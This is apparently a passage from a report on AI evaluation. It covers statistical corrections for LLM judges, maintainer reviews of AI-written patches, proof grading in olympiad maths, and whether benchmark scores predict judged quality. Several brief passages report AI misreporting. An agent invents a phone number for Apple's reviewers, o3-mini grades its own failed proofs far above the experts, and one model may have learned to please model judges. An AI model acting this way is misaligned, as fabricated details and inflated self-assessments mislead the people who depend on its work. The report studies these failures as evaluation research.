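The gain over human grades alone is modest. For the best weight, Chen and colleagues' variance formula can be rearranged to show how many human grades the combined estimate is worth:

$$m_{\text{effective}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\,\dfrac{n}{n+m}},$$

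where $m$ is the number of human grades, $n$ the number of other judged responses, and $\rho$ the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.26, so the judge's 500 extra verdicts make 200 human grades worth about 246. Even a million verdicts would make them worth only 271.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests that a judge is worth using if $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between its verdicts and human grades, is at least 0.4, and is too poor to use below 0.2. At 0.4, combining 200 human grades with unlimited judge verdicts would give an estimate as precise as one from 333 human grades alone. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human grades. Fifteen is a bare minimum, since that many grades alone would give a standard error of about 13 points for a score near 60%.

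Researchers often check that a judge agrees well with people and then run statistical tests on its raw scores. Arawjo found in simulations that this produces too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This may be because even a small consistent bias looks significant when a judge has little random error. In one demonstration, the imagined researchers combined several judges, used two human raters and reached "substantial agreement", but the judge's scores still showed a highly significant difference where none existed.

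A correction can't make up for a judge that is nearly useless. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. The judge's verdicts on Gemma's answers were so uninformative that the estimate must have depended almost entirely on the hand-graded questions, where Gemma probably did unusually well by chance.

Lee and colleagues raise a different objection, that the hand-graded responses may contain a different share of right answers from those in the benchmark. Their simulated judge has $a = 30\%$ and $r = 10\%$. If 75% of the hand-graded responses are right, the judge also passes 75% of them and seems to need no correction. On a benchmark where the true score is 50%, it passes 60%, and prediction-powered inference with $\lambda = 1$ leaves that figure unchanged. The inverted formula gives the correct 50% because its correction uses only the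 judge's error rates.

That advantage holds only if the error rates are the same in both sets, and Fiedler's results show that they can differ greatly. The safest design is to grade a random sample of each model's responses to the benchmark itself. Each new model requires more grading, but this design avoids both assumptions.

### Tasks with no true grade

The rates $a$ and $r$ are undefined for a letter of condolence because it has no right answer, and so is the true score that a correction is supposed to recover. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements. Where neither is true, they suggest that the target may have to be a distribution of human judgements.

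We can estimate how a particular group of people would respond, such as how often a randomly chosen hospice nurse would prefer model A's letter to model B's over a stated set of prompts. We treat each nurse's vote as an observation, without claiming that it is correct. Prediction-powered inference still works, because it requires only a random sample of votes and the judge's verdicts on both the pairs of letters the nurses voted on and other pairs. A different group of voters could give a different answer without either group being wrong.

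A win rate can also hide how much voters disagree. If model A wins 60% of the votes, everyone may prefer it on 60% of the prompts, or 60% of people may prefer it on every prompt. One vote per prompt can't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator needs several people to vote on at least some of the same pairs of responses.

Judges may not save much human work on such tasks. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of about 55,000 human comparisons of chat models. If the votes were evenly split and had no ties, that would correspond to a $\rho^2$ of about 0.13, below Arawjo's minimum. To address this, the paper trains a classifier to identify comparisons where the judge is likely to agree with people.

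Lee and colleagues also applied the inverted formula to votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each vote as correct. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes to measure its error rates. The correction removed most of the bias in six models' win rates, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality. The measured error rates also include differences in taste between voters, so they would change with a different group of voters even if the judge stayed the same.

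When a platform uses earlier votes to choose which models to compare next, the votes are no longer a simple random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings based on such votes. Its inferences remain valid even if the statistical model of people's preferences is wrong, which is useful when no single set of ratings can reproduce all the votes.

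## The same work graded by machine check and by expert review

Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of one set of coding tasks, and reviewers accept 30% of its patches on another set. The reviewers may be stricter than the tests, but the second set may also be harder or have vaguer instructions. Researchers can rule out the other explanations by having a program and an expert grade the same responses, so that any difference between the two scores comes from the graders.

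If $b$ is the share of responses that pass only the machine check and $c$ is the share that pass only expert review, the machine-check score exceeds the expert score by $b - c$. Experts' time is expensive, so researchers often show them only the responses that passed the machine check. Researchers can then measure $b$, but they are assuming that $c$ is close to zero.

Machine checks and expert reviews of the same work can differ without either being wrong. For example, tests can correctly show that a patch works, and a reviewer can still reject it because it is too hard to maintain. Experts also disagree with each other, so a fair comparison has to allow for noise in their verdicts.

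### Eighteen software issues

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described a small comparison of this kind in its August 2025 *Research Update*. It chose 18 issues that developers had already resolved in two open-source projects. The developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the original developer's tests.

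The agent's work passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 points either way. METR's staff then read 15 submissions, each for a different issue, and judged whether the project could merge them (add them to its code) without substantial extra work. They found that none of the 15 met this standard, including the four that had passed all the tests.

| Problem found by the reviewers | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
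|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from core functionality, the submissions that passed had about as many problems as those that failed. For example, one issue asked for a function that extracts part of a string without splitting an emoji. Its 26 tests mostly check what the function returns, so they would pass even if the function were undocumented.

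METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. The average for all 15 submissions was 42 minutes. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code.

The study shows that code can pass its tests and still need work, but four passing submissions are too few to show how often this happens. Even if half of all passing submissions were good enough to merge, all four would fail review about 6% of the time ($0.5^4$). The reviewers knew that an AI had written the code, and they weren't maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Both projects are large and have strict standards for documentation and testing, so a smaller project might have accepted some of the submissions.

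### Maintainers review 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published a larger study that dealt with several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches addressed 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, all 95 from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch, though they may sometimes have been able to tell from the style.

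The main analysis assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed SWE-bench's tests. OpenAI's audit found that some of those tests are too strict, so this assumption may slightly underrate the models. To check it, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on one issue. Correcting for this rate barely changed the results.

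The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Most of their objections seem to have been minor, since they rated about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 70% of the issues and the maintainers accept them on 34%. The adjusted acceptance rate is

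$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%,$$

which means that the model's patches win acceptance half as often as the human ones. The test score needs no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests. In this example, the adjustment reduces the gap between the tests and the maintainers from 36 points to 20.

Across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. If $t$ is the average test score and $m$ the average unadjusted acceptance rate, then

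$$t - m = 34.9, \qquad t - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2.$$

Solving these equations gives a test score of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the patches that passed the tests, which is 58% of the rate for human patches. METR says that about half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after the adjustment. The averages suggest that the share is closer to 40% after the adjustment and 60% before it.

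The adjustment uses the formula for correcting a judge's score, with a false rejection rate of 32% and a false acceptance rate of zero. But maintainers probably accept some bad patches too. If they accepted one in ten of them, about half of the passing patches would be good enough, instead of 58%.

The 68% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's standard errors don't account for this uncertainty. At the ends of that interval, the average gap would be about 16 or 30 points, so the existence of a gap is well established but its size is uncertain.

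The gap remains even if minor objections are ignored. When METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores still fell by roughly half. The tests had missed functional errors in some rejected patches, which didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Other rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

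Test scores can also rise without a similar rise in acceptance. The acceptance rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches moved from failing the tests to being rejected only for code quality. GPT-5's patches had more quality problems than those of the Anthropic models.

The gap was 18 points on scikit-learn, 23 on Sphinx and 43 on pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so the pytest figure may reflect the reviewer's strictness as much as the project's standards.

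METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, on which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. These estimates are unstable because SWE-bench's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but they show how much the choice of grader can affect a forecast based on time horizons.

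The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. When METR included only models that were state of the art at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

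METR doesn't conclude that the models could not write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. But METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

The study is good evidence that SWE-bench Verified scores overstated how much of these models' work was ready to merge. It can't show how large the gap is for the much stronger models of late 2026. Those models don't seem to have reached professional standards everywhere. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

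### Writing the maintainer's standards into the benchmark

Reviewing every new model's patches by hand would be slow and expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that tries to automate the maintainer's decision. More than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain and wrote down what a patch would need for them to merge it. They spent over 40 hours on each task.

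| What the maintainer wants | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | It must pass tests. On complex tasks, a language model first adapts the tests or the code so that harmless differences in naming don't matter |
| The code builds cleanly and follows style rules | The project's own commands must run without errors |
| The patch includes useful tests | Those tests must fail when run on the old code |
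| The patch leaves unrelated code alone | It must stay within limits on files and size, and a model sometimes checks which parts changed |
| The code is readable and fits the project | A model reviews it against written instructions |

Some of the criteria are "blockers", which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, so a model's average score can't be higher than the share of its patches that meet every blocker. If that share is 50% and those patches earn 90% of the available weight on average, the model's average score is 45%.

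One task is to send every warning in a program through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch gets zero, although the problem would probably take only a few minutes to fix.

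The task writers tested their criteria by trying to pass them with deliberately bad patches and by checking that valid alternative solutions would pass. Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but describe it in one place as a reduction in false positives and in another as a reduction in all misclassifications.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Some of these criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the patch should fix both.

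| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The gap between the first and last models in the table grew from about 10 points to 28 in the new version of the benchmark. Stricter criteria may have contributed, but the tasks changed too. The same problem affects comparisons with other benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on the first version of FrontierCode, but the two benchmarks differ in both tasks and graders.

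A score of 49.1% is only a prediction of how many of the model's patches maintainers would merge. No maintainer looks at the patches. They are graded against criteria that maintainers wrote earlier, some of which a language model applies. The standard may also be higher than the one projects use. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found subtle faults in the merged code. METR's maintainers likewise rejected about a third of the human patches.

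### Right answers and valid proofs

In mathematics, a program can grade a solution by its final answer alone, while an expert reads the whole solution and checks that every step follows from the ones before it.

In early 2025, models were doing well on competitions such as AIME, which ask only for a final numerical answer. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave 11 models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which require full proofs. Experts marked each proof out of seven points. The best model averaged 12.6 out of 42, and seven models scored below 5%. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) also found that models' olympiad proofs lacked rigour, and concluded that checking final answers was not enough to assess reasoning.

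The low USAMO scores don't isolate the effect of grading, because the problems are also harder than AIME's. But one USAMO problem shows how the two grades can differ. It asks for all positive integers $k$ that make a certain expression a whole number, with a proof. In one attempt, the model QwQ worked out that every even number satisfies the condition, but boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer. QwQ's average mark on this problem was zero, so if it had boxed the full answer, exact match would have passed a solution that the experts gave zero.

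In *The Open Proof Corpus* (June 2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues ran the cleaner comparison. They asked models for complete solutions to 112 problems from four competitions that mark only final answers. Expert judges then decided whether the reasoning was valid in the solutions with correct final answers. The project's 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it.

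Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, so an exact-match benchmark would have shown little difference between them. When they also needed a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only about 8% of its final-answer accuracy, while o3 lost almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

Petrov and colleagues report that models often found a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, which may explain some of these losses. This can be a good way to find a numerical answer, but it doesn't prove that the answer is correct. Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems and in geometry.

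The judges were much more consistent than METR's maintainers. Two judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had graded. If each judge makes mistakes independently with probability $p$, then

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2,$$

which gives an error rate of about 5%. That isn't negligible next to Gemini's 8% loss. But most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked a mistake, so the judges may have passed more bad proofs than they failed good ones. The true losses could therefore be slightly larger than the reported ones.

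These results are now out of date. By October 2025, leading systems had reportedly solved five of the six problems from that year's IMO, according to *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025). Formal proofs have improved even more. In Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid proofs in ordinary language for almost 83% of 114 university competition problems, while the best model for Lean proofs solved less than 19%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis released that month was also in Lean.

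If the formal statement faithfully expresses the original problem, a Lean proof that passes the mechanical check also meets the expert's standard for correctness. Experts may still want a proof they can follow and learn from.

Grading proofs written in ordinary language is still difficult. In the USAMO experiment, o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points where the experts gave 0.9, even though it had a marking scheme and a correct solution. Newer graders are much better. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with experts on 840 solutions from 14 models. The models' average grades from the automatic grader and from the experts correlated at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, but the paper still recommends that people check individual grades. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models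 on expert-graded USAMO solutions and found considerable room for improvement. It says that checking such proofs still relies mainly on experts.

### What the mechanical check leaves out

In both fields, the machine check covers only part of what the expert wants. It tends to miss less when the rest of the work is closely tied to that part. A difficult competition problem is hard to answer correctly by luck, so most of the reasoning behind a correct answer is often sound. But code can run without good documentation, and in METR's first study the documentation was often poor whether or not the code passed its tests.

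The gap also depends on the model, so no standard discount applies to a mechanical score. Subtracting METR's 24 points from a new model's test score would be a mistake, just as subtracting Gemini's 8% from o3's accuracy would have been. Two models with the same mechanical score can differ greatly in the quality of the work the check doesn't cover.

Adding more checks, as FrontierCode does, can close part of the gap. But some of the gap comes from disagreement among experts about what is good enough, and more checks can't settle that. Such disagreement seems to be a bigger problem for code than for proofs, since the maintainers rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had merged.

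The flaws that a machine check misses matter more for some uses than for others. An engineer who needs only the final number from a calculation may not care whether the model could prove it, and poor documentation hardly matters in a script that someone will run once and delete. For a library that other people will maintain for years, the maintainers' verdict is more relevant than the result of the machine check.

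## How the same models fare on verifiable and non-verifiable tasks

METR's maintainers and the olympiad judges graded work that a program had also graded. Comparisons between different kinds of task are less direct. Researchers give the same models, say, a mathematics test and a writing test, and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. If they do, a buyer could choose a model for writing reports by its mathematics score, which costs much less to obtain than expert reviews.

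### A general factor, found mainly in verifiable tests

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why models' scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together. A benchmark's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied this method to 156 models and ten benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variance in scores. Humanity's Last Exam had the lowest loading on this factor (0.768) and GPQA Diamond the highest (0.943), so the factor explains about 59% of the variance in Humanity's Last Exam scores and 89% in GPQA Diamond scores. A model that does well on one of these benchmarks therefore appears likely to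 do well on the others.

But none of the ten benchmarks consists of non-verifiable tasks. Two are multiple-choice tests (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro), and AIME 2025 has numerical answers. Four run code or inspect what an agent has done, and IFBench checks format rules. Humanity's Last Exam and AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, compare free-form answers with reference answers. The factor shows that scores on these benchmarks predict one another, but it provides very little evidence about which model would do best on a non-verifiable task, such as writing a letter of condolence.

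*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied a related method, principal component analysis, to 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, also all verifiable (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond). One component explained 90% of the variance. However, newer models are better at nearly everything, which makes scores rise together even if the underlying abilities are largely unrelated. When Krakauer removed the trend over release dates, the share fell to 77%. On a set of four benchmarks, the share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for the newest group, but that group had only four models, too few to confirm a change.

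Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It gives the same warning about release dates. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main component explained about half of the variance, and a weaker one distinguished models that were good at agent tasks but worse at vision and mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all Claude models.

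The same essay offers two explanations for the main component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. The component should extend to judged tasks if the first explanation is right, but only as far as developers have worked on those tasks if the second is. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) described the question as still open.

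*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied factor analysis to the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including 19 in which the models wrote text that another model, DeepSeek-R1, graded. The eight resulting factors didn't divide the tasks by answer format. One factor combined a summarisation task with mathematics problems, perhaps because both require exactness, while two question-answering benchmarks, GPQA and TriviaQA, loaded mainly on different factors.

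This is mild evidence that verifiable and judged tasks don't draw on two separate abilities. But several of the 19 writing tasks, including TriviaQA, have reference answers, and few resemble the advice or reports that people ask models for. The open models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

### Correlations with preferences and rubric scores

Some studies have directly compared benchmark scores with judged quality. Maimon and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings as their measure of quality for the 13 models that appeared in both sets of results. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) and *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, used people's choices between models' answers. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compared four model judges' rubric scores for agents' work with a mechanical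 check of the results.

| Benchmark score | Judged score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 tasks, some of them judged | Chatbot Arena rating | 0.86 (rank) |
| Estonian exams | Human preference in Estonian | 0.86 |
| Estonian news summaries | Human preference in Estonian | 0.44 |
| Average of Basque benchmarks | Human preference in Basque | Above 0.80 (rank) |
| Average of Spanish benchmarks | Human preference in Basque | None |
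| Checked results in spatial biology | Rubric score for the same run | 0.36 |

The high correlations come from broad tests in the language people were using. Some English and Spanish benchmarks had large negative correlations with preferences in Basque, because models that improved in Basque became worse in the other languages.

The Estonian results also show that benchmarks with tasks closer to ordinary use don't necessarily predict people's preferences better. Exam scores predicted preferences much better than news summary scores did, even though writing summaries is closer to what users ask for. The choice of grader probably made the summary scores less predictive, since ROUGE counts words shared with a reference summary and misses much of what makes a summary good.

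Maimon and colleagues found that Arena ratings, which are based on votes, were only weakly related to the factors for numerical and factual precision and for graduate-level reasoning. The task that best predicted those ratings, a version of the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, had a rank correlation of about 0.97 with them. That correlation is likely to be high partly by luck, because it is the highest of 44, each calculated from 13 models.

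The spatial biology correlation of 0.36 means that the checked result accounts for only about 13% of the variation in rubric scores. This correlation should be lower than the others because it compares single runs, which are noisier than a model's average over many tasks. A model's averages on the two measures could also differ. Gemini 3.5 Flash had one of the strongest records on the mechanical checks, but its mean rubric score was only 46.5%, lower than those of the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The paper suggests that its rubrics may be partly responsible. All four judges ranked the models in much the same order, so using a different judge wouldn't have removed the discrepancy.

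Correlations also depend heavily on how different the models are. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Where and What to Reward*. They trained eight versions of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, and varied only the source of the prompts and the reward. The reward came from a verifier that checked the final answer, a reward model that predicts human preferences, or a mixture of the two. The table gives the results for the untrained model and four of the eight versions. Another language model graded the answers on the two chat benchmarks on the right.

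| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The trained versions have nearly identical scores in mathematics, but their AlpacaEval 2 scores differ by a factor of two. The gap on Arena-Hard remained (77.0 against 62.8) after adjusting for style, so longer or more heavily formatted answers don't explain the difference.

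Across the eight trained versions, the correlation between MATH-500 and AlpacaEval 2 is only 0.08. Adding the untrained model, which is much worse at both, raises it to 0.75, so one weak model is enough to make mathematics look like a good predictor of chat quality. A study that includes both old and new models will tend to find a high correlation for the same reason, but that correlation may not help a buyer, who is usually choosing between a few leading models with similar scores.

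### Step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and writing

Researchers can also make one change to a model and measure how it affects performance on each kind of task. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) compared models that reason step by step before answering with counterparts that answer directly.

| | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | WritingBench (writing) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.9 → 67.3 | 71.2 → 71.8 |
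| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.6 → 73.9 | 78.2 → 79.1 |
| DeepSeek (V3.1 → R1-0528) | 43.9 → 87.5 | 78.8 → 79.0 |

Liu and colleagues report these results as relative changes. Qwen3-8B gained 222% in mathematics and 0.8% in writing, which makes the contrast look enormous. But a relative change depends on the starting score, and the models started much lower on AIME. Comparing points isn't fair either, because a point on AIME is one per cent of the problems, while a point on WritingBench is part of a judge's mark. If a judge gives almost every competent essay between 70 and 85, a large improvement in the writing might add only two or three points.

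Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI capability has this problem. A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test has probably shown more ability than someone who gets four, but isn't 50% better at mathematics. Elo ratings have a clearer unit, the odds of winning, but those odds don't translate into an amount of ability either.

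Comparing each gain with the spread between models on the same benchmark partly corrects for differences in scale. On AIME, the three models that answer directly score from 20.9 to 43.9, a range of 23.0 points. Reasoning added 43.6 to 49.3 points, about twice that range. On WritingBench, the same models span 7.6 points, and reasoning added at most 0.9, less than an eighth of the range. The judge's scores therefore differed between models but barely changed with reasoning, so a compressed scale doesn't explain the whole contrast.

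This comparison still rests on three pairs of models, and it would mislead if a scale were more compressed at the top than in the middle. A fairer experiment would measure how much larger a model without step-by-step reasoning would have to be to match the gain on each task, which would put both gains in the same unit. People would need to compare the written drafts without knowing which model wrote them, since a model judge might overlook the kinds of improvement that reasoning produces.

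Reasoning may have helped so little with writing because the models used it mostly to plan and rarely went back to look for faults. In mathematics, they often checked an answer or abandoned a failed approach. Liu and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B to criticise and revise its drafts, which raised its WritingBench score from 71.8 to 83.8, higher than Claude Sonnet 4's 81.8. The model's writing score evidently had room to improve, even though reasoning had raised it little before. But the training reward came from another model's verdicts, so some of the gain may come from learning what model judges rate highly.

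### Whether models improve fastest where answers can be checked

A common explanation for such results is that developers can use a mechanical check as the reward when training a model on mathematics, but have no comparable check for a letter of condolence. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) says that models trained to write without a verifier tend to produce fluent but low-quality text, often called "AI slop".

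Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, from July 2025, is the best-known statement of this argument. It predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. More precisely, it says that a task is easier to train on if

- everyone agrees what a good solution is,
- checking one takes seconds,
- many can be checked at once,
- the check closely tracks quality, and
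- solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed.

Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others.

The essay's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have solved them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei also points out, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few well-known non-verifiable benchmarks that could show slower progress, and those often have no score that would count as solving them.

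Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues apply the argument to benchmarks themselves in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. A benchmark task has to be specified precisely and checked automatically, and a task that precise can also be optimised for. Some software platforms now run both benchmarks and training, so a model may have been trained on tasks very similar to the test, even if the test questions were not in its training data. If so, its score partly reflects how much of this training it had, and may overstate how well it would do on work that nobody has turned into a training task.

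The experiment by Yin and colleagues supports part of this explanation. Training with a verifier alone never raised the AlpacaEval 2 score above 35.1. More data didn't seem to help, since an earlier model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3. But the version trained only on chat prompts, with a reward model that was given no reference answers, did as well on MATH-500 as the one trained on mathematics with a verifier. Most of the gain in mathematics therefore didn't require a mechanical check. The reward model may have learned to recognise sound reasoning from people's preferences. However, the trained model was small and its training run was short, and training with the verifier still gave slightly better results on the hardest competition problems.

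An exploratory analysis of the tasks behind METR's time horizons also did not show the expected pattern. GPT-5.4 inspected each task and rated it on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent could easily check its own score and whether the task needed new ideas. The analyst then compared four models' success rates with the rates predicted from each task's length. If easy checking helped, the models should have done better than predicted on tasks that were easy to check. Most of the effects were small and uncertain, and one of the three that the analyst had considered most promising was the opposite of what was expected. Only one property, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, was even barely significant, and only on one of three measures.

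This is a weak test of the wider argument because a program can grade every task in the set. It tests whether ease of checking explains differences among verifiable tasks, so it can't show how models would compare on non-verifiable ones. The analyst still believes that models' abilities are uneven and attributes the null result mainly to the limits of the data and method.

Progress on hard-to-check work may also be steadier than it looks. In another experiment, a researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce part of a well-known AI safety paper. In the paper, two programs debate which digit an image shows. One of them lies, and a third program, which sees very little of the image, picks the winner. Each model made three attempts, which the researcher checked against 14 requirements.

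The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded pass-or-fail, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Some of the later attempts failed because of a detail, such as a missing minus sign that made the two debaters cooperate instead of compete. As under CL-bench's strict rule, a modest gain on each requirement can produce a large jump in the pass rate. If the requirements are independent and the chance of meeting each one rises from 80% to 95%, the chance of meeting all 14 rises from 4% to 49%.

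Pass-or-fail judgements of research ideas or reports could hide similar progress. Someone who rejects every draft from three generations of models might conclude that nothing has changed, even if each generation came closer to being acceptable. But this task was a piece of code with a correct version, so people could list what that version needed. Nobody has shown that the same can be done for judging which research questions matter. Epoch AI also considers it unknown how far the gains from this kind of training carry over to tasks that are harder to verify.

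### Open-world evaluations and professional work

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations, in which researchers test models on a few long tasks in real settings and read the records of what they did. People can step in if an agent gets stuck on something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA, while an ordinary benchmark might count getting stuck as a failure. The aim is to find out what a model can do under good conditions, whereas a benchmark measures how well it does on average.

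In the first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, which also required a privacy policy, several forms and a review by Apple. The process cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Most of the rest was spent on repeatedly checking the app's status. The agent made two errors, one of which needed human help. It forgot where the right login details were, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. Grading the agent only on whether the app was published would have counted the run as a success and missed the invented number.

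A single success shows that an agent can complete a task, but not how often it would. An agent that succeeds only one time in 20 could have produced the same result by luck. Open-world evaluations are also hard to repeat, because websites and review processes change and the amount of human help can vary. They are more useful for finding what benchmarks miss than for ranking models.

Other tests of professional work fall between the two approaches. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects from freelancing websites, and people compare the AI's work with a human freelancer's. Andon Café, which Epoch AI also describes, is a real café that an AI agent owns and runs.

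Results from late 2026 show rapid progress on the more structured parts of office work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Yet even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was among the models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee in Hong's tests. A model family can therefore do well at operating office software and still produce work that falls short of what an employer would expect. Because the tests differ in both tasks and graders, it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from stricter judgement.

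## Building a mixed task suite and combining its scores

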